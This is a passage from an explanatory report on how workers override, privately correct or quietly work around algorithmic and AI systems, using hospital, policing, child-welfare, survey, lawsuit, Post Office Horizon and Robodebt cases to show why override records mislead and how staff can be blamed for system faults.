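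Qi and Wang also cite a more encouraging study of demand forecasting by Brau and colleagues. A well-designed process for combining human and machine forecasts did substantially better than the machine alone, and better than the usual practice of letting people adjust the machine's forecasts. Firms may therefore gain more from deciding how staff should add their knowledge than from allowing or forbidding overrides in general.

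A firm also has to choose the right measure of success. Qi and Wang describe research by Wang and colleagues in which AI made customer service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings. A manager might conclude that staff should override the AI less if he judged them by speed, but more if he judged them by ratings.

### Guidelines and warnings in hospitals

Doctors who depart from written guidelines set aside general advice for a particular patient, as they do when they override software. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures, and many doctors did no better than if they had departed at random. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other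 people to follow medication guidelines in their own care. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, which would be a good reason to let them depart from it, or they may just be overconfident.

Hospital software also warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and even a very high override rate can be reasonable. Suppose a warning concerns two drugs that seriously harm one patient in 200 when taken together, while switching to a weaker alternative causes equally serious harm to one in 50. Among 1,000 such patients, overriding every warning would harm five and obeying every warning would harm 20. The best doctor would override nearly all the warnings and obey them only for the few patients for whom the combination is especially risky. A hospital would have to check how its doctors treated those few patients to know whether the doctors were paying attention.

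A hospital can see whether two drugs harm a patient only if the doctor overrides the warning against combining them. Most overrides turn out well, even when the doctor never read the warning. With these numbers, a doctor who ignored 100 warnings in a row would have about a 60% chance of seeing no harm, and might conclude that the warnings are useless.

### Approving and stopping coding agents

Software teams can check whether an override was right more easily than courts or hospitals can. When a programmer rejects a coding agent's proposed change, the team can still test the change on a copy of the program. It could test a random sample of rejected changes to estimate how many were good. But tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a copy of the program can't show how customers would have reacted.

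The share of an AI agent's actions that programmers approve is as poor a measure of oversight as an override rate. A programmer may approve nearly everything because she has read each step and found nothing wrong, or because she prefers to watch the agent work and stop it when it makes a mistake.

The number of times people stop an agent is a weak measure of how well they supervise it. A programmer may interrupt because the agent has made a mistake, but also because she forgot to mention a requirement or has changed her mind. A team could also compare the code its members accepted with the code still in use a month later, and ask why they changed the rest. This would come too late for actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's data. For those, the team could check whether people read requests before approving them by occasionally inserting a harmless fake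 request that nobody should approve.

Programmers' own impressions cannot reliably replace such measurements. Qi and Wang describe a randomised experiment from 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. The developers expected the tools to make them over 20% faster and afterwards still believed they had saved time, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Coding tools have since improved so much that the slowdown may no longer apply. But developers who can misjudge whether a tool saves them time may also misjudge how many of its errors they catch.

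## Private corrections at work in fieldwork and surveys

Override records don't show private corrections, so researchers have to watch them happen or ask people about them afterwards. A few researchers have spent months or years beside staff who work with predictions and scores. They have seen staff edit the software's output before passing it on, adjust its inputs, pretend to follow it, and build their own replacement for it. Surveys cover far more workers, but their questions are mostly about other things.

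### A police station that quietly replaced its software

The fullest account is *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva. Between October 2016 and April 2019, one of them spent 565 hours observing the intelligence department of a police station in a large Dutch city. The Dutch police had built a system that predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes would happen, and coloured the risky squares on a map. The station's managers decided where to send patrols but never really looked at the map. The department's intelligence officers, who until then had been low-status back-office staff searching databases for the police, had to turn it into advice.

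At first the officers copied every prediction into a weekly list, which meant selecting a time slot from a menu 168 times. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use. The officers then started keeping only five of an average of 28 time slots and two of an average of 56 places. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts.

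Up to this point, the editing was part of the intelligence officers' job. After a trial of the system, evaluators had recommended that the officers update, interpret and explain its predictions, and the data scientists who built it agreed.

Some of the cuts look doubtful, though. The officers removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, but the software already accounted for how recent and frequent burglaries had been, so the officers were counting the same fact twice. The removed predictions were also the ones that would have shown whether the software could predict burglaries in places with no recent burglaries.

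The officers also found what looked like real faults in the software. When people come home at 18:00 to a burgled house, the police report gives a time range for the burglary, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that the software used only the start of this range, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They suggested another method to the data scientists, who replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer reported that the software was predicting car burglaries in areas closed to cars, a data scientist answered that the location really was a parking area.

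After exchanges like these, the officers gave up on getting the software changed. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that stored and sorted past police reports and calculated burglary times as a weighted average of the reported ranges. The tool made no predictions. The officers drew their own conclusions from it and used the official system, if at all, to confirm what they already thought. Their fix for the burglary times helped one station, but police across the country were using the apparently faulty system.

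The managers never noticed the switch. The head of intelligence told his staff to keep such choices away from management, who "just need a clear recommendation". The officers presented their advice on a single slide without a source. Managers often looked at their phones during the presentation and usually did what the slide recommended.

This was only partly private, since the whole department knew about it and intelligence officers from different stations discussed the need to replace the predictions. But neither the managers who relied on the advice nor the developers who could have improved the software learned what had happened to the predictions.

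Even before the officers replaced the predictions, their editing made the software's value hard to judge. While they were discarding most of its output, the station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and in internal messages the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The drop could have come from the software, the officers' additions, or burglars switching to other crimes. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, another paper on intelligence officers in police work, reports that police came to believe more in the objectivity of algorithmic decisions, even though the advice they received was largely the intelligence officers' own judgement.

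The edits also put back information about individuals, which the police had kept out of the software to prevent profiling. The intelligence officers sometimes added a suspect's name and picture to a prediction, with encouragement from managers and one of the data scientists. Anyone who audited the software for profiling would have missed this, because the officers added these details after the software had made its prediction.

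It is unclear whether the officers' advice was better than the predictions it replaced. The station could have found out by saving each week's raw predictions and comparing both the predictions and the advice with the crimes that followed. Since patrols may prevent the crimes they are sent to look for, the station would also have had to choose at random each week whether to follow the predictions or the officers' advice.

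### Adjusting what goes in

Staff on the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, who caught some of the wrong scores described in the previous section, can influence a score through the information they enter. Nine call screeners and four supervisors explained their work during about 37 hours of observation and interviews. Some tested how the software behaved by running the score without a relative, then running it again with the relative included. One person mentioned holding back on allegation types that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly.

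A worker who holds back in this way corrects the score before it appears, so it already seems reasonable to her and she has nothing to override. She may have good reason to do this, since staff believed that some high scores came mainly from parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other. But the software also uses the allegation types from past reports, so a softened entry could lower the family's score the next time someone calls, when a different worker may be on duty.

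The people who designed and ran the system had told staff little about how it worked because they feared that staff would manipulate the inputs. Staff responded by experimenting with the inputs to find out.

Much of the disagreement on the hotline was open. Staff talked about odd scores across their desks, and supervisors could override the software if they wrote down a reason. In one case the calculation wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the high score. It would have been a private correction if a worker had removed him, recalculated the score and told nobody.

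Sometimes an AI doesn't work at all until someone changes its inputs. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of this at a university. A staff member wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to ask Microsoft's Copilot about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log was on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for one faculty, which was too much for the model to process. The staff member wrote a script that condensed the log into short reports, and Copilot worked from those.

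The script worked around a limit of the AI rather than correcting a wrong answer, but it hid the AI's weakness as a private correction would. Colleagues saw a chatbot that could answer questions about the fund, but not the work that made this possible. If the script dropped some transactions, Copilot's totals would be wrong and few people would know to check the script.

The account gives one person's side of a dispute with a manager who had publicly questioned their job title. It is better evidence of how a workaround comes about than of who was being unreasonable.

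### Playing along

Sales staff at a large telecoms company avoided their new software almost entirely while claiming to use it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) describes the two-year field study of the company by Pachidi, Berends, Huysman and Faraj. The company's 100 account managers sold to other businesses. They got to know customers at lunches and sporting events, and kept track of their customers' family lives. The company then introduced algorithms that used past data to identify what customers might need.

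The account managers said they were using the algorithms to find sales opportunities, but worked much as they had before. The data scientists who had introduced the technology hid how little the account managers used it and declared it a great success. Management believed them and adopted the technology fully, and the account managers then lost their jobs.

*Make Way for the Algorithms*, the journal article on this research, calls the account managers' behaviour *symbolic conformity*, pretending to comply while avoiding real change. The account managers objected to the whole way of working and not to particular suggestions, so their behaviour need not have involved correcting errors. But it misled management in the same way as private correction does. If an account manager won a contract over lunch and said the algorithm had pointed him to the customer, management would have counted the sale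 as a success for the algorithm.

If the account managers had objected openly, they might have kept their jobs, or management might have replaced them sooner. They could at least have asked for a fair trial, such as serving half of the customers the old way for a year. Instead, management made a radical change without real evidence that the new way of selling worked better.

The Dutch intelligence officers also hid how little they relied on an algorithm, yet they gained influence from it. This is probably because police managers thought the predictions were useless without somebody to interpret them, so the officers shared the credit when the algorithm seemed to succeed. The telecoms company was using its algorithm to replace the account managers' expertise, so each apparent success made the managers look less necessary.

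In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin compares web newsrooms with criminal courts and reports that journalists and legal professionals both limited the influence of algorithms through foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Foot-dragging and gaming can easily go unnoticed, but open critique isn't private. Her comparison suggests that resistance to algorithms isn't limited to one profession. Such resistance isn't always correction, though, because people may drag their feet over correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

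### Why people keep quiet

Staff at the Dutch police station and on the Allegheny County hotline corrected errors privately even though they had a way to report them. The intelligence officers could email the data scientists and met them about twice a year, but the data scientists rejected the officers' findings. Hotline staff could write comments for the people who maintained the score, but they rarely received an answer they found useful, and some doubted that anyone used their comments.

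If people stop reporting errors because the developers don't reply, a better form won't help much, but replies might. An employer could test this by answering the error reports of a randomly chosen half of its staff, explaining each time what the developers had found and changed. If the people who get answers keep reporting and the others gradually stop, the lack of replies was the problem.

Reporting also takes time. Hotline staff had to write out a reason whenever they overrode the mandatory label, which they found tedious. The designers wanted the extra step to make people reflect, but it also made agreeing with the software easier than overriding it.

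Fear also affected how staff used the tool. A county analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the label. Nobody had told staff how many overrides were too many, but several felt they had exceeded the limit in some months. Some said they occasionally followed a score against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. In the simple model of blame described earlier, a penalty for wrong overrides leads to either deference or hidden repairs, and this office seems to have had both.

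Pachidi mentions that people often play along with a new system they disagree with for milder reasons, either because they have no time to question it or because they don't want to look like bad colleagues.

Other workers want to protect a client from a rule. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a two-year study of an agency in Wisconsin, in which a researcher observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The state requires the agency to use an algorithm that assesses a foster child's needs and recommends one of five levels of foster care. Of those interviewed, 80% said they had to use the recommended placement, although in their experience children were more likely to do well with relatives. The algorithm also did not account for how few foster homes there were.

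These workers may be able neither to override a recommendation nor to carry it out. If the area has no free home at the recommended level, the child has to live somewhere else. Staff at the agency discussed their cases with each other in meetings of an hour or more, so colleagues had plenty of chances to hear about a bad recommendation. It is harder to get that knowledge from the agency to the state, which decides whether to keep the algorithm.

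Recordings of such meetings can reveal things a decision log would miss. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. A middling score isn't a clear recommendation, so a caseworker who ignores it hasn't overridden the software. The scores and decisions alone would not show whether she had considered the score and found it unhelpful or never looked at it.

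Professional pride and status are harder to establish as motives, because few people give them as a reason. The intelligence officers said they trusted their own figures more because they could explain them. They were also pleased to have gone from waiting for orders to having what one called "a seat at the table". They might have lost some of that standing if managers, who admired the algorithm, had learned that the advice no longer came from it.

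Such reasons need some caution, since people usually prefer to give researchers reasons that do them credit. Researchers' own observations are stronger evidence, such as hearing the head of intelligence tell his staff at a meeting what to keep from management. Fieldwork also can't show how common any of this is, because each of these studies covers only one or a few workplaces, and a workplace where everybody openly reports the software's mistakes might never attract an ethnographer.

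Private corrections deprive new recruits and the people affected of information, as well as developers and managers. A new recruit learns the official method and has to find out how the work is actually done. Suppose a resident complains that the police keep patrolling her street, and a manager tells her in good faith that an algorithm chose it. If an intelligence officer actually chose it, she will dispute the algorithm instead of the officer's decision.

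### What the surveys count

Surveys cover thousands of workers, but in less detail than fieldwork on a few dozen people. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, summarise a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helps fund their research at the University of Melbourne. It also sells advice on using AI, so it has some interest in findings that companies need more guidance. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the survey is far larger than most.

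| What workers reported | Share | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | Unchecked acceptance |
| Avoiding revealing when they had used AI | 61% | Concealed use |
| Passing off AI-generated material as their own | 55% | Concealed use |
| Using AI instead of collaborating with colleagues | About half | Fewer occasions for open discussion |

The 66% are workers who have relied on AI output without checking it, and the figure doesn't show how often they did so. Someone who did it once, for a trivial task, counts the same as someone who never checks anything. Relying on unchecked output also isn't always a mistake, since some errors do little harm.

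The shares in the first two rows add up to 127%, so if both rows describe the same AI users, at least 27% have both relied on unchecked output and hidden their use of AI. Nobody else would have known to check that output for the errors AI tends to make.

People who hide their use of AI are also likely to correct it privately. An analyst who pretends to have written a market report herself can't easily tell her colleagues that the chatbot invented two of its figures. The 61% is therefore some evidence that private correction is common, but it can't be used to estimate how common, because some of these workers never notice an error and others may report errors to the AI's developers without telling their colleagues.

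Workers sometimes hide their AI use for reasons other than fear. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hwang and others in which workers assumed that clients could spot AI use, so they disclosed it only passively, even when the clients wanted to be told. Some employers could probably get more disclosure by asking for it.

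Checking AI output seems to have become a recognised part of working with AI. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by another Lee and co-authors. These workers said their critical thinking had shifted towards verifying AI output, fitting it into their work and looking after the result. People who verify output will sometimes find mistakes and fix them. They usually do this alone with a chatbot, so the corrections stay private unless they mention them.

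Lockey and Gillespie report that workers with more AI training and knowledge use AI more critically and make fewer errors. Fewer than half of employees said they had received any training or policy guidance. The link with training may exist partly because careful people are more likely to sign up for courses, so an employer who trains everyone may see a smaller benefit than the survey suggests.

### Cleaning up after a colleague's AI

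Workers who don't check AI output often leave the checking to somebody else. *Workslop* is a recent word for AI-generated material that looks good but does little to advance the task. Lockey and Gillespie cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers had received workslop from colleagues in the past month. Each piece took them almost two hours to deal with, and the researchers estimated the cost at $9 million a year for a firm with 10,000 employees.

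Choudhuri and colleagues give similar figures for US desk workers. They report that 38% had received workslop, and that these workers estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month on it. In a firm of 10,000 people, that would be about 12,900 hours a month, or the working time of about 80 full-time employees.

These estimates are rough. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, who are more likely to buy it if they think their staff work badly together. Respondents estimated their own lost time, and may have been annoyed when they did. They also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, since many people hide it, so some of what they called workslop may have been bad work done without AI.

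Someone who receives a faulty AI draft from a colleague can send it back or repair it herself. Sending it back may offend the colleague, and repairing it may be quicker than discussing it. If she repairs it, she has made a private correction of an AI that she didn't use. The colleague concludes that the draft was fine and sends her another one. The survey figures include the time recipients spent dealing with such work, but they don't separate time spent on silent repairs from time spent on complaints.

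The colleague may still lose respect without knowing why. Recipients of workslop often thought the sender less reliable, creative and trustworthy. If they keep this to themselves, the sender gets no chance to improve.

Sometimes nobody inside the firm catches the errors. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 report for the Australian government that contained several AI-generated errors. Newspapers report cases like this because the correction is public.

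Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what people think they owe each other when they share AI-supported work. They drew up a list of obligations that covers preparing the work, sharing it and taking responsibility for it. Microsoft sells AI tools and its staff use them routinely, so opinions there may differ from those in a benefit office. The list also describes what workers expect of their colleagues, and people may expect others to be open about AI errors while still fixing their own in silence.

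### How a survey could ask about private correction

None of these survey figures measures private correction itself. A survey could easily ask, "The last time you found a mistake in an AI's output at work, who did you tell?", but the answers would depend heavily on how many people find mistakes.

Suppose that in one office, 60 of 100 workers noticed an AI error last month and 20 of them fixed it without telling anyone. In another office, 10 of 100 noticed an error and eight fixed it privately. Private correction is more common in the first office as a share of all workers (20% against 8%), but much more common in the second as a share of those who noticed an error (80% against 33%). A survey would need to report both figures, and even then it would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

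Workers may also not know that they are using AI. The Wisconsin staff recognised the assessments they filled in every day but didn't think of the automated parts as algorithms, even though those parts frustrated them. They might well have answered no if asked whether they had ever corrected an AI. Surveys would be safer naming the software and asking about its scores or drafts.

Some workers would be reluctant to admit to a private correction, especially if their employer were running the survey. Researchers often deal with this by giving a random half of participants a list of four harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, here "I have fixed an AI's mistake without telling anyone". Participants report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the average is 1.8 in the first half and 2.1 in the second, about 30% have made a private correction,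 and the survey can estimate this without anyone having to admit to one directly. The method needs a large sample because small differences between the two halves can arise by chance.

An office could also collect some of the evidence from its software. Many systems replace a suggestion when someone changes the inputs and recalculates. If the software also saved the original suggestion, an auditor could find the files in which an input and the suggestion both changed before the handler accepted it, and ask the handler why. This would reveal the repaired employment record in the benefit office, but not the hotline worker's softened entry, because she chose her words before the software had calculated anything. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a relevant argument that a judgement nobody voiced or witnessed can't be reliably recovered from a record of what a system did.

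## Inquiries and lawsuits where staff could not safely override a system

Courts and public inquiries can uncover some of what a decision log leaves out, because they can make an organisation hand over its emails, contracts and staff appraisals. These records show how a worker can have a formal right to reject a computer's output but no safe way to exercise that right.

### A target for matching the prediction

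In the United States, many older people get their public health cover through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the insurer decides how long it will pay for the stay. UnitedHealth, one of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

The families of two dead patients sued in 2023, alleging that the companies used the software to deny care in breach of their insurance contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

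If the goal applied to each patient, a care coordinator could depart from a 17-day prediction by only about four hours. If it applied to an average over 20 such patients, she could add 3.4 days in total, so she could give one patient an extra week only by sending others home earlier than predicted. In the override rule given earlier, a worker expects blame only for overrides that turn out to be wrong, but under a target like this she would be penalised for the right ones too.

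It would also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose a patient needs 24 days, the software predicts 17, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If she then goes home, her recorded stay matches the prediction exactly. Someone would notice the error only if she appealed or returned to hospital and they connected that with the prediction.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not determine coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

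In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" in the named patients' cases, but the court refused. Evidence on that question alone might not have revealed the problem, because a doctor can sign every refusal herself and still fear the consequences of not signing.

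The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it appraised, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care. The documents must go back to November 2017, before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can look for changes in how managers treated staff.

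The order also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict. A stricter policy could have caused that increase without the algorithm. The court did not decide whether the tool determines coverage.

That remains unproven. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for class certification, in which a court decides whether they may sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August, *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) still disputed whether the companies could add a new defence.

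### Shortfalls that subpostmasters paid themselves

The British Post Office's Horizon is an accounting system, not AI, but it put its users in a similar position. It calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Faults sometimes made that figure too high, so money seemed to be missing. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes what subpostmasters, who run local branches, could do about these apparent shortfalls.

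Subpostmasters had to use Horizon, which had no function for disputing its figures. At the end of each trading period, they had to cover any shortfall with their own money or have it taken from their future income. They could ring a helpline, but the Post Office treated a shortfall they had challenged there as an undisputed debt. They also understood that they could lose their posts if they did not pay. Some who couldn't pay entered false figures to hide the shortfall, which is a crime.

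Paying the shortfalls made the books balance, so the accounts no longer showed any sign of a software fault. Private corrections hide faults in the same way, but many of the people who paid had complained loudly. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) describes the case of Jacqueline McDonald, who made 256 calls to the helpdesk about transactions and balancing in the period just before the audit that led to her suspension. She says she got no meaningful help. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting and, on her barrister's advice, to theft, and a judge sentenced her to 18 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

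Many subpostmasters told the Inquiry that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with balancing problems. The Inquiry reports individual accounts like these without ruling on them. A subpostmaster who believed she was the only one had good reason to doubt herself. Suppose she thought a software fault and a mistake in her own branch were equally likely, and that if the software were at fault, there would be a 95% chance that other branches had reported it too. If she was then told, falsely, that no other branch had, she would be right to lower her estimate of the chance of a software fault from 50% to about 5%.

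The Post Office had the information to correct her. In an early dispute over £1,041 with Alan Bates, who later led the subpostmasters' campaign, it wrote that it had needed a consistent approach "for all such cases". According to a passage in the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, this wording shows that his case was not isolated. The Post Office wrote off his debt, which settled the matter for him but did not warn anyone else.

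Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, also kept logs of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to see them, but the Court of Appeal knew of no prosecution in which the Post Office had disclosed them. A subpostmaster therefore had to prove that a loss was not her fault, while Fujitsu, with which she had no contract, held the best evidence.

Convictions then made Horizon look more reliable. An internal Post Office report of 2010 cited successful prosecutions as evidence that subpostmasters were guilty and the software was sound, but those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to admit false accounting because it was less likely than theft to lead to prison. When defendants did so, nobody tested the data at trial. The 2010 report also warned against an independent review, partly because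 any sign that the Post Office doubted its system would halt all its prosecutions.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched in 1999 that it could show false losses, and subpostmasters complained almost at once. The Post Office did not appoint independent reviewers until 2012, and the High Court accepted the subpostmasters' main arguments only in 2019. By then, the Inquiry estimates, courts across the United Kingdom had convicted roughly 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and the Post Office had suspended thousands of subpostmasters. The families of 13 people who killed themselves attribute the deaths to the affair. The Inquiry has made no finding on the cause but considers a connection a real possibility.

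The subpostmasters argued in court that the Post Office had several duties, including a duty to disclose whether similar problems had occurred elsewhere. Such disclosure would have let subpostmasters learn that others had faced the same problems. The judge accepted all the implied terms they proposed, with one minor amendment, according to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*.

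The Post Office has apologised, and its chair admitted in a statement, *We apologise unreservedly*, that it "did not listen to postmasters". The Inquiry has published only the first volume of its report, on the human impact and compensation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote on 8 July that the other five volumes were still some months from being ready. He had begun sending the legally required warnings to the people and institutions he intends to criticise.

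### Robodebt and the staff who spoke up

Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme compared recipients' yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. Where it lacked better evidence, it spread the yearly income evenly across every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand money back even though that person had reported everything correctly.

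Before Robodebt, compliance officers tended to check such mismatches with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong. The scheme therefore removed much of the human checking before anyone had to decide whether to override the system.

Some staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about wrong debts, and later gave evidence to the Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The scheme still continued until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

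Taylor's warning is a counterexample to the idea that errors persist mainly because workers hide them. She told the person with the most power to act, yet ending the practice took more than two years and a court case. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### Who takes the blame

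The subpostmasters were in what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls a *moral crumple zone*. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she argues that a person in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This can happen by accident or by design.

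If the idea is right, blame should go to whoever is nearest the failure, even if somebody else had more control over it.

| | Nearest to the error | Able to change the system | First to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Subpostmaster | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Subpostmaster |
| Robodebt | Benefit recipient, compliance officer | Government | Benefit recipient |
| nH Predict (as alleged) | Care coordinator, medical director | UnitedHealth and naviHealth | Patient |

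Horizon is the best example of a system that staff could not safely override. Subpostmasters could neither inspect the software nor change it, yet they paid for its errors and some went to prison. They were blamed partly because they were closest to the system, but also because the Post Office repeatedly told them that they were liable for any loss. The High Court found that this misstated their contracts. An organisation that makes people answer for a system they can't control can also change that arrangement.

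The term also should not be used to excuse everyone who works with a faulty system. The Inquiry accepts that some shortfalls came from mistakes in branches. The Post Office's approach was unfair because it treated a shortfall it could not explain as proof of such a mistake.

The other two cases harmed members of the public, so the metaphor fits the workers less well. The Royal Commission mainly criticized ministers and senior officials for Robodebt, not compliance officers. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are suing companies, not the doctors who signed refusals. But if UnitedHealth persuades the court that its doctors made every decision freely, the doctors will look more responsible for any that were wrong. An employer could make the same argument about a handler who has the right to override the system, as Article 14 of Europe's AI Act requires.

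### What a database of incidents adds

Three cases are few, and researchers have tried to find patterns in many more. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, started with 1,256 incidents from a public database built mostly on news reports. They used the language model GPT-5 to pick out 286 that had happened at work, and could match 214 of these to a list of job tasks. (Their abstract speaks of 1,524 reports, while their account of the method gives 1,387 news reports for the 286 incidents.)

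They also asked 202 workers which traits they would want in an AI for each task, using twelve pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical. They then used the language model to assess, from the news reports, whether the AI had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this test, a mismatch between the AI and what workers wanted caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%.

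This figure is less informative than it seems. The most common mismatch by far, in 59% of the affected tasks, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer could count as not precise enough, and few workers would ask for an imprecise one. The model's judgements agreed well with those of two researchers, but agreement may be lower on new incidents, because the team improved the model's instructions for two of the three classification steps and then retested them on the same 100 incidents.

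De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. They surveyed 197 developers, none of whom had built the systems, about the traits they would prefer, and attributed a mismatch to developers if those preferences differed from the workers'. This is some evidence that developers and workers want different things, but weak evidence about who caused a particular incident.

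The study did not measure how often workers tried to override an AI, but a few of its incidents involve systems they could not override. In one, nobody could override software's decisions about sending out field technicians, even though the software raised false alarms. Engineers said the automation team had been unable to turn off the bot in cases that only a person could understand. In another, Amazon's software decided which delivery drivers to dismiss, mainly based on punctuality and with little human feedback. Drivers lost work over delays caused by traffic or bad weather.

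### Why scandals do not give a rate

Cases that reach a court or newspaper can prove that something happens, but not how often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 organisations punish staff for overriding software, and 5% of them end up before an inquiry, compared with 1% of the other 800. That makes ten inquiries into organisations that punish overrides and eight into the rest. Someone who read only the inquiries would find punishment in more than half of them, although only a fifth of all the organisations punish overrides.

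The bias can also run the other way, because some faults will never reach an inquiry if penalties keep staff quiet and victims believe they are alone. Horizon's faults took two decades to come out in court. A better estimate would need a random sample of organisations, including ones with no known failures. Researchers could ask staff in each what happened to the last person who rejected the software's output, and check the answers against appraisals, complaints and an audit of some decisions.
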